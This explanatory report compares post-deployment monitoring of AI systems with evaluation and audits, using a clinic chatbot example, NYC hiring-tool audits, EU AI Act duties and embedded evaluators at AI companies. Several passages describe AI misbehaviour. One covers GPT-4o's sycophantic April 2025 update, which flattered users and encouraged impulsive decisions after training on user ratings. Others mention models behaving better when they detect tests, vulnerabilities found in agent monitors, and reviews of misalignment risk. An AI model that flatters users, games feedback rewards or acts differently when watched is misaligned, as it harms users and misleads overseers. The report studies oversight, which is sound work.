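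Fewer errors should eventually mean healthier patients, but the study couldn't confirm that they did. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the tool failed to help, because an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size would have required answers from about 24,000 patients in each group, and the study didn't have that many visits.

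### GPT-4o and the flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that passed its evaluations but failed within days of release because it was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One fed users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into training as an additional reward, which makes a model more likely to produce replies that people rate highly. OpenAI believes the combination weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check, though it called this an early assessment.

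Before launch, OpenAI's fixed tests of behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version while the rest keep the old one, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for it either, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company decided to launch because of the good test results, despite the testers' vague unease, and later described this as "the wrong call".

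The A/B test measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, which had also helped to train the update. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better on this or any similar test. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, attributes the problem partly to too much focus on short-term feedback. A person may enjoy being told to quit a job, rate the answer highly, and regret quitting a few days later.

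The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early use, user feedback and internal signals over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was fast compared with the 54 days that OpenAI may have needed to discover the Medicare breach. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so the flawed model still reached a great many people in those few days. The problem was unusually easy to see, and a flaw that affected only conversations about bereavement might have lasted much longer.

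This episode doesn't clearly favor monitoring over evaluation, because the A/B test itself measured live use and the human testers, who were part of the evaluation, came closest to finding the problem. OpenAI doesn't say which signals persuaded it. But the company did learn that people had begun using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" to a degree it had not seen a year earlier, which no score could have shown. Such use had not been a main focus of its safety work. It matters because a sycophantic answer about stopping psychiatric medication can be dangerous, while one about a spreadsheet formula is only irritating.

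OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block releases over behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, even when other metrics look good. It also promised to give expert testers more weight, invite volunteers to try some updates early and announce even subtle changes. By the release of GPT-5, the company was measuring sycophancy both on a fixed set of messages and on real traffic, according to its own report as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. On the fixed set, the main GPT-5 model did nearly three times better than GPT-4o. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. A threefold improvement is a fall of about two thirds, so the fixed test predicted the live result fairly well.

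### When evaluation draws on live use

The clinic nurse's monthly reading is part of the monitoring plan, but it is also a performance evaluation because she scores a sample of answers against a standard. If the clinic also surveyed the patients whose answers she scored and linked those answers to hospital records, and did this every week, the evaluation would cover live use, users and outcomes. It would then be hard to say what monitoring added.

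Evaluators are beginning to test models on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* points out that developers usually pick test prompts because they are difficult, dangerous or adversarial. A model that fails 10% of such prompts may fail far less often in ordinary use, or in different ways. To estimate how a new model will behave, OpenAI instead analysed about 1.3 million real conversations, with identifying details removed, for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether a problem would become more or less common. Models also judged that they were being tested about as often in these simulations as in real use, which removes one common reason to distrust good results, that models may behave better when they detect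 a test.

Even so, the conversations come from people using earlier models. If the new model is much better at reading X-rays, more people will upload X-rays, and the old conversations will contain few of them. The prediction can therefore be accurate for earlier uses but miss the one that grows fastest after release.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* places evaluation and monitoring in one cycle. A team starts from "critical user journeys", such as a member of the public checking symptoms or a doctor summarising notes. Each journey specifies a user, a goal and the steps in between. The team then uses benchmarks, autoraters and expert review to assess accuracy, safety and usefulness, first for the underlying model, then for the product, and again after release. It needs to assess all three qualities because an accurate answer can still be dangerous, for example if it gives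 precise details that help someone to harm themselves.

Evaluation gives the monitoring team its scoring methods and a baseline. Monitoring shows evaluators where real questions differ from the test set and how people change their prompts as they gain experience. The paper proposes using those findings to shape the requirements, training and tests for the next version. The plan is sensible, but the paper offers no data on whether teams that follow it catch more faults.

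Evaluators particularly need this feedback when they use simulated users, language models that play a patient or customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than the real people, and a more capable model didn't necessarily make a more realistic user. A chatbot that has dealt only with agreeable simulated patients may do badly with a confused or angry real one.

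An evaluation can also involve real users without measuring what happens to them afterward. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers offered 5,960 US adults either an ordinary chatbot or one of two versions of an assistant that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the assistants' conversations as more comprehensive than the chatbot's and about equally safe, and the assistants' users more often said they felt prepared. The survey came immediately after the conversation, so it couldn't show whether the appointment went better. A later survey could, but it would still be an evaluation of how well the assistant performs the task the researchers built it for.

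An evaluation measures how well a system does a defined task, even when it uses a live sample and complete outcome data. Monitoring also has to establish whether people are still using the system for that task. The difference can depend on the form a nurse uses to score the system's answers about medication. If the form has boxes only for a wrong dose, a missed warning and an unclear sentence, she is evaluating the answers. If it also has a line for what the patient was trying to do, and someone reads those lines, the same hour of work can reveal that parents have started asking about infants.

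Suppose a hospital has a tool that summarises patients' notes, and doctors begin using the summaries to decide who can go home that day. Expert reviewers might find every summary accurate, and readers might be happy with them, even if one leaves out that the patient lives alone on the fourth floor. Nobody wrote the reviewers' standard with discharge decisions in mind. Someone has to notice the new use and decide whether the hospital wants it before anyone can write a standard for it and start scoring.

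## How does monitoring differ from a periodic audit?

Suppose an insurer will cover the clinic only if an outside firm audits the chatbot every January. The auditors start from written criteria, such as the rule that a pharmacist answers every question about combining drugs. They collect evidence by reading logs, interviewing receptionists and sending test questions. They have no stake in the chatbot, and the people whose work they examine can't dismiss them. After two weeks they sign a dated judgement on whether the clinic met the criteria, which the insurer uses to set the premium.

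The nurse's monthly reading has few of an audit's features. She works for the clinic, no outsider relies on her conclusions, and she can follow up on anything odd, even if no criterion covers it. Her work also never ends in a final verdict.

Auditors vary in how independent they are of the company they audit. An internal auditor may come from another department of the same company, and a customer may audit its supplier. An outside firm is more independent, but the client usually pays it, and the firm has an interest in being hired again.

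### Auditing an organisation and auditing a system

An audit of the clinic's processes would check whether someone has the authority to restrict the chatbot and whether the quarterly reviews took place. An audit of the chatbot's behaviour would check the replies. The clinic could hold and document every review while its chatbot approves Nurofen for patients on warfarin. Ojewale and colleagues cite a proposal to audit language models at three levels: the governance of the organisation, the model itself, and the application built on it. Only an audit of the application would be likely to reveal that receptionists approve replies without reading them.

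ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, mainly sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including assigning responsibilities, assessing risks, monitoring performance and carrying out internal audits. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets them, normally for three years with a shorter check each year. Certification auditors would therefore ask to see the clinic's monitoring plan and evidence that staff follow it. But the organisation largely chooses its own measures and thresholds, and the certificate doesn't include the chatbot's error rate.

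New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit of behaviour. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a rule that employers may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The law isn't specific to generative AI, but it can apply to a language model that ranks CVs. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups:

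impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, but it requires the employer to publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had students search the websites of 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Some may not use such tools, and employers decide for themselves whether the tools they do use are covered. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer that has published nothing is exempt or ignoring the law.

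In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for enforcement had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department mostly waited for complaints, but rejected applicants have little chance of knowing that a program was involved. The city also lacked basic monitoring data on which employers use these tools and for which decisions, so nobody can say whether 18 audits is nearly all of those required or a small fraction.

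### What an interval costs

If a lasting fault is equally likely to begin on any day, and auditors always find faults that are present, an annual audit will find it after six months on average. One fault in four will last more than nine months before auditors find it. The clinic's brand-name fault led to nine unsafe replies in 20 weeks, so at the same rate it would lead to about 12 in six months.

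Periodic audits may miss short faults entirely. If auditors test only how the system behaves on the day they visit, their chance of encountering a fault is its duration divided by the interval between visits. For a 30-day fault and annual visits, that is 30/365, or about 8%. Some faults are shorter, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o, which was in use for about five days.

| Interval between checks | Average delay in finding a lasting fault | Chance of meeting a 30-day fault | Chance of meeting a 5-day fault |
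|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 6 months | 8% | 1.4% |
| Three months | 6.5 weeks | 33% | 5.5% |
| A month | 2 weeks | 99% | 16% |
| A week | 3.5 days | 100% | 71% |

The table is generous to auditors because it assumes that they notice every fault present during their visit. If they notice a lasting fault with probability s, and each visit is an independent attempt, then

average delay = interval/2 + interval × (1 − s)/s

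Suppose the clinic's auditors read 400 recent conversations at random. About nine in every 40,000 conversations contain an unsafe reply about a brand name, so the sample has about a 9% chance of including at least one. At that rate, annual audits would take about 11 years on average to find the fault. An auditor who thought to send a few dozen questions with brand names would probably find it in an afternoon. A longer interval between audits matters less if the auditors know what to test, but knowing that is harder when nobody has imagined the fault.

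More frequent audits reduce the delay but cost more. If an audit costs C, lasting faults begin λ times a year, and leaving one in place for a year does damage worth H, the yearly cost of auditing every T years is roughly C/T + λHT/2. The cheapest interval is

T = √(2C / λH)

With audits at $10,000, one fault a year and H at $80,000, the best interval between audits is half a year. If the clinic's monitoring quickly catches three in four of these faults, λ falls to a quarter of its value and the best interval doubles to a year. Putting a price on patients' injuries is uncomfortable and the inputs are guesses, but the formula shows why good monitoring can justify less frequent audits. The clinic's chart of medication questions signalled a problem in week five, sooner than any affordable schedule of outside audits would.

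Monitoring can miss lasting faults too. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers for known chemical and biological threats that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A classifier that doesn't run produces no flags, so staff watching the number of flags might take the lack of them as a good sign. An annual audit on a random date would have had a 92% chance of falling within those eleven months, but it would have found the gap only if it covered those classifiers. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, but its reviews concern sabotage, automated research and misalignment.

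### When does an audit go out of date?

An audit's judgement applies to the system the auditors examined. If a clinic's AI system is audited in January and the supplier changes the model in February, the judgement may no longer hold. The EU AI Act handles this for high-risk systems by requiring an assessment before release, monitoring afterwards and a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

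It can be hard to tell when a modification is substantial. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes an imagined system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's engineers also make changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians want a full reassessment. Twelve institutions have bought licences, so the answer affects more than one hospital.

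Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same if it keeps its function, the requirements it has to meet and the degree to which it meets them. The emergency system has probably become a new one by this test, unless the provider had planned for such changes in the original documentation. Taken literally, the test is too strict for generative systems, because any measurable dip in quality would make the system a new one that needs a new assessment. The test is more useful as a set of questions for deciding whether an old audit still applies. Between audits, only monitoring can show whether quality has changed.

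Audit findings for one copy of a system may not apply to another copy in use at the same time. Auditors who examine a supplier's chatbot at a clinic where a nurse reads every medication answer learn little about its use at a clinic where nobody checks them, even if both clinics run the same model.

### What an audit trail must hold

Auditors can examine what happened before their visit if someone has kept the records. Suppose an annual audit includes all stored conversations. If the clinic deletes its logs after 30 days, there is a (30 + 30)/365, or about 16%, chance that any part of a 30-day fault is still on record. Keeping logs for six months, the minimum that the EU AI Act sets for the automatic logs of high-risk systems, raises this to about 58%. The clinic would need a full year of logs to be sure its auditors could examine the fault, and they would still have to find it among 100,000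 conversations.

Stored conversations don't show why the system behaved as it did. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail, a chronological record of technical changes and the decisions behind them. They illustrate it with an invented bank whose chatbot answers mortgage questions. A customer follows the chatbot's advice, and the bank's underwriters later find the recommended mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile. The table applies their requirements to this case.

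| Part of the trail | What it holds | What the bank could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Name, version, source, licence, intended and excluded uses, and the person responsible | Whether anyone had approved the model for this kind of advice |
| Adaptation | Versions of the training data, instructions, search index, tools and safety rules, with the author of each change | What information and rules the chatbot had that day |
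| Evaluation | What testers tried, on which questions, and which limits they knew of at approval | Whether anyone had tested cases like this customer's |
| Release | Which version served which customers and when, its settings, and any emergency fixes | Which version gave the advice |
| Decisions | Approvals and waivers, with their reasons, scope and dates | Who allowed the bank to skip a test |

Ordinary engineering logs lack the information in the last row more often than any other. Software can record automatically that a new version went live at 14:10, but somebody has to write down that a manager waived the usual test because the old version was failing.

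Auditors also need to know that nobody has altered the trail. A common solution is to store a short code with each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous entry's code. If someone changes an approval date, the codes from that entry onwards no longer match. Auditors can detect altered entries this way if they hold a trusted copy of a recent code, but they can't detect events that nobody recorded.

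Much of the audit trail is also held outside the bank. The company that trained the underlying model knows which data it used and which tests it ran before release, but the bank may receive only a summary. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want providers and deployers to use shared identifiers, so that an auditor can connect their records without either company handing over everything.

### What an outsider can check

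Audits are slow, but they can test assumptions that the monitoring team cannot easily test itself. Suppose the clinic's nurse reads 200 medication answers and finds six harmful errors. An outside pharmacist rereads the 194 answers that she passed and finds four more. The nurse has caught only 60% of the errors, and the true rate in the sample is 5% instead of 3%. Her monthly figures could have stayed at 3% for years because she was applying the same standard each time.

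An auditor's independence from the provider also matters when the findings are unwelcome. A manager who chose the chatbot may be slow to conclude that the choice was a mistake, and staff may hesitate to insist that it was. An outside auditor has less to lose by saying so, especially if the report goes to someone other than the manager.

METR has also tested companies' monitoring directly. One of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also found new vulnerabilities in a similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October. Both exercises concerned the companies' internal agents, but a provider could commission the same kind of test for the classifiers used to monitor its customers' conversations.

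#### METR's October 2026 review

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Misalignment here means that models pursue aims their developer didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

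The monitoring described in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) largely concerns the company's own use of its models, so METR's criticism doesn't directly apply to the monitoring of customers. Jurkovic and colleagues also call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the report, without inspecting the systems it describes, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review still gave the public a less favourable view of the monitoring than Anthropic's own report had.

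A review can also change the document being reviewed. In May 2026, METR published its original review of part of Anthropic's previous risk report, along with an updated version that accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

### Continuous auditing

Continuous auditing can find problems sooner than an annual audit. Software compares every transaction, or a frequent sample, with fixed criteria and reports exceptions. For example, a program could check each night that a pharmacist had approved every reply about combining drugs. This would cut the average delay in finding a lasting breach from six months to about half a day.

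Rao and colleagues call it compliance monitoring when the clinic's own staff run the program. When an outside firm runs it and reports to the insurer, it is closer to an audit. The software may be identical, but the two arrangements differ in who chose the criteria, who can switch the program off and who sees the exceptions first.

The nightly program would probably have missed the Nurofen reply. The chatbot's routing rule didn't recognise brand names, so it never labelled the question as one about combining drugs. If the program relied on those labels, every labelled question would have a pharmacist's approval and the clinic would pass the check every night. A nurse who read ordinary conversations without checking for compliance with a particular rule might have noticed the problem.

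Frequent contact can also reduce an auditor's independence. A firm that tells the clinic every morning what to repair will soon be judging its own advice. One remedy is for the clinic to run the nightly checks itself and for the outside firm to test periodically whether those checks work.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have had outside evaluators working inside the companies on a continuing basis. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why. Outside evaluators used to test a model shortly before its public release, when the company might already have been using it internally for months. Testing the finished model also can't show whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs, or how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo, which tests models for deception, has an interest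 in this conclusion because it has become an embedded evaluator itself, but the argument is still sound and applies equally to a chatbot already on sale.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. It also says it does not simply publish the evidence because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, though its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish than METR.

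OpenAI followed in November by making agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The table compares the terms of these agreements with those of METR's earlier review in October.

| | METR's October review | METR inside Anthropic | Assessors inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they may see | The internal version of the risk report | Internal tools and data, much as an employee would | Material within a scope agreed for each assessor |
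| What they may publish | The review, unless Anthropic vetoed it | Their findings, with no company veto | Their findings, independently |
| What the company may hold back | Any part of the review | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information; it may also ask for a delay |

The loss of the veto is a real change, as Boero emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but the right to remove passages can still matter a great deal. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that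 could help other developers move faster.

METR could disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning and have to decide how far to trust METR. Investors similarly have to trust a company's auditors, since they never see the invoices behind the accounts. But financial auditors work to detailed public standards and can lose their licences, and AI evaluators don't yet have comparable standards or penalties.

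The arrangement did produce a finding that the company might not have chosen to publish. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

#### How independent are they?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR itself discloses, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. He also considers METR too small for the task and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Banks can't dismiss their regulators, so this last point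 weakens the comparison that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew with the supervisors who work inside banks.

Gyges was writing in September, before Anthropic published the terms, and the ban on vetoes addresses part of his case. METR also took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic's research, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The objection about size is harder to dismiss. Bot Mutiny puts the staffing at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, with about 15 interviews. That may be enough to examine one question at a company of Anthropic's size, but not to monitor all of its products. Rules about redactions also won't remove the social ties.

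Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them and publicly report what they find. That would make embedded evaluation more like an audit, with the claims as its criteria. A developer could still omit a claim it expected to fail, so evaluators would need some say in which claims are included. Apollo also warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company ignores their findings when making decisions.

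Like a monitoring team, embedded evaluators stay for months and can see changes as they happen. But their published work so far has mostly covered the models' capabilities, the companies' safeguards and the use of AI inside the companies. METR's study of how customers use Claude was part of the separate pilot with Anthropic Insights. An evaluator embedded at Anthropic might discover that a classifier had stopped working, but would have no particular reason to notice that patients had begun asking a clinic's chatbot about doses for infants.

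## Who must monitor, and who can see enough to do it?

European law makes providers responsible for monitoring high-risk AI systems. Deployers must monitor the systems in daily use and tell providers what they learn. Most generative systems aren't legally high-risk, so their providers monitor them under a voluntary code, under their own policies or not at all. Even a willing provider may lack the evidence it needs. In healthcare, for example, different organisations hold the transcript of the conversation, the record of who checked it and the record of what happened to the patient.

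### Article 72 and the deployer's duty

Article 72 of the EU AI Act has four paragraphs. As amended in July 2026, they provide that:

1. The provider must set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks.
2. The provider must collect and analyse data on performance throughout the product's life, so that it can check whether the product still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The data may come from deployers or from other sources. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the product interacts with other AI systems. The duty doesn't extend to sensitive operational data held by the police.
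3. The provider must work from a monitoring plan, which is part of the product's technical documentation. The European Commission must publish guidance on these plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027.
4. A provider that already has a monitoring plan under certain other EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices, may add the missing elements to that plan if the protection is equivalent. Financial institutions have a similar option for systems such as credit scoring.

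The Commission originally had until February 2026 to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, partly to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. A binding template would have made plans easier for authorities to compare. But it would have had to suit both a program that ranks CVs and one that marks exams, and a provider can fill in a template without learning much about its users.

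The Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. If the Commission meets its deadline, providers of Annex III systems will have the guidance three months before their duties start.

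Holistic AI's *Article 113* page shows that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, not Article 72, which is in Chapter IX. That chapter has applied since 2 August 2026. Even so, Article 72 probably binds nobody yet, because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. The same reasoning applies to the incident reports that Article 73 requires.

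Many older systems will stay exempt from the high-risk rules even after those dates. A system that a provider put on the market before its start date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are new copies of the same type and model. A CV-screening assistant first sold in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without a monitoring plan. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

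Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change, but this is open to dispute. *Silent Updates* (2026), a paper on what developers disclose after release, notes that governance frameworks often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining them. A change in how people use the assistant wouldn't end the exemption, because the assistant's design would stay the same.

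According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* page, a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a high-risk system, must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must alert the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. It must report a serious incident to the provider immediately, then to the authorities and any importer or distributor. These duties start on the same postponed dates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page.

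Article 72 obliges the provider to collect data that deployers "may" supply, but gives it no express right to demand them. Article 26 obliges deployers to inform the provider only "where relevant". Providers can get more of this data by writing more specific instructions. For example, the provider of a CV-screening assistant could instruct employers to report each month how often recruiters accept its ranking without opening a CV. Reporting that figure would then be part of the employer's legal duty, which it would not be if the instructions were only to "monitor for errors".

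The Act also requires deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies, but that many can't show that these policies cover the relevant AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Generative systems that Article 72 leaves out

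Whether a generative system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider gives it. General chatbots, writing aids and image generators normally fall outside the category, however many people use them. The clinic's chatbot probably does too, as long as its supplier sells it for booking appointments. Having a "safety function" can make a system high-risk, but the European Union now specifies that systems meant solely for user assistance, convenience or service efficiency don't have one. Some systems in the fields listed in Annex III also fall outside the category if they pose no significant risk, but their providers must document that assessment and register the system.

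The supplier of a booking chatbot therefore has no duty under Article 72 to find out whether patients have begun asking it about medicines, although such questions would show that the chatbot needs closer supervision. Article 25 of the Act partly remedies this, because an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. But Article 25 does not apply if patients simply start asking different questions, because no organisation has changed the system's purpose.

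Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows two further exemptions. Systems released under free and open-source licences are exempt unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no deployer's duties, so a father who asks a chatbot about his child's fever doesn't have to monitor anything.

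### Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice

The AI Act gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models separate duties concerning "systemic" risks, which are risks of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out how developers can meet these duties. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list. A developer that doesn't sign still has these duties and must show in another way that it meets them.

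Measure 3.5 covers post-market monitoring, which is meant to gather information on whether a model's systemic risk may have become unacceptable and whether the developer needs to update its Model Report. In that report, the developer justifies the release to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Developers also commit to making their best efforts to gather information for forecasting when their models will reach higher levels of risk.

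Signatories must monitor what the model can do, what it tends to do, which tools and permissions it has, and what effects it produces. If they sell products built on their own model, they must monitor the model inside those products. The Code gives eleven examples of methods, which developers must consider but need not all use:

- Some rely on people coming forward, through user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and bug bounties (payments for finding flaws).
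- Others look outside the company. Staff can talk to affected groups, support independent research or public evaluations, and search forums, software repositories and known malware for patterns of use.
- The rest use the developer's own records, such as privacy-preserving analysis of logs, breaches of its terms of use, and reasoning that the model produces but outsiders can't see.

The measure also requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model. The evaluators get the most capable version on the market, a version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the reasoning of both. Testing the less guarded version can show how much protection depends on safeguards that someone might get around. Developers may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions. Developers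 normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The access requirement lapses if the model counts as no riskier than one already assessed as safe.

The developer may have to update its Model Report because of what this monitoring finds. Before release, it must write down the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, much as the clinic listed its assumptions. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code gives the example of a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems. Suppose a developer judged a model safe partly because it could only answer questions, and biotech companies then connected it to automated laboratories. The developer would have to reassess the risk even if the model hadn't changed.

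Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If a planned change to a model calls for an updated report, they must finish the assessment before releasing the change.

Commitment 9 of the Code covers serious incident reporting separately and sets its own deadlines. Reporting overlaps with monitoring because developers consider the methods in Measure 3.5 when looking for incidents. An incident report must also describe any related patterns found through monitoring, including data on near misses.

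The Code goes further than Article 72 in some respects, especially on outside access. But it covers a narrow class of risks, and a developer could follow Measure 3.5 carefully without learning that parents ask a clinic's chatbot about doses for infants. The Code also allows for developers knowing only part of what happens to their models. They must document how companies integrate a model into other systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information".

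### The United States

The United States has no general federal duty comparable to Article 72, but a memorandum from the White House budget office includes continuous monitoring requirements for federal agencies. Medical devices have their own rules, and the California and New York laws require reports of certain incidents. For most other products, monitoring depends on what companies choose to do or promise in contracts. The NIST report by Rao and colleagues, which sets no rules, lists "Who Monitors?" as an open question. It also lists poor sharing of information about data, model components and incidents as a problem common to all kinds of monitoring.

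NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop in May, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority about a qualifying event. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society for learning and prevention. A gradual shift towards medical questions isn't an incident, so it would fall under information sharing. An American company that notices such a shift generally doesn't have to share it.

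### One conversation, four partial views

After hours, a father asks a clinic's chatbot how much paracetamol syrup to give his seven-month-old. It gives him the dose for a two-year-old. The clinic bought the chatbot from a supplier, which pays a large developer to run the underlying model on the developer's servers.

| Who | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The request, including its text if the contract allows; the model version; the supplier's total traffic | Which clinic it came from, and whether anyone checks the replies |
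| Supplier (the chatbot's provider) | The conversation, the standing instructions, the leaflet that the chatbot consulted, and traffic from all its clinics | Changes inside the model, practices at the reception desk, the child's medical record |
| Clinic (deployer) | The conversation, the missing approval, the child's record, any complaint | Whether other clinics have the same fault |
| Father (user) | What he asked, how much he gave and how the child is | Whether the dose was right |

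*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides the information needed for monitoring into three kinds. Ziosi and colleagues used the same division in April 2026.

Model integration and use covers which products run on a model, in which industries and with how much traffic. The company that hosts the model usually has this information. Application use covers what people do with a product, such as the questions they ask and the tools the product uses, and the product's developer usually has this information. Impacts and incidents covers what happens to people afterwards. Nobody in the chain reliably has this information, so it has to come from reports, surveys, medical records or economic statistics.

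In the case of the wrong dose, the developer could say how many health products use the model, the supplier could count questions about infants, and the clinic might learn that a child had become ill. Stein and colleagues give another example, from hiring. Usage data could show that many employers rely on the same few systems to screen CVs. A bias in one of those systems could shut the same applicants out of many jobs, while each employer would see only its own rejections.

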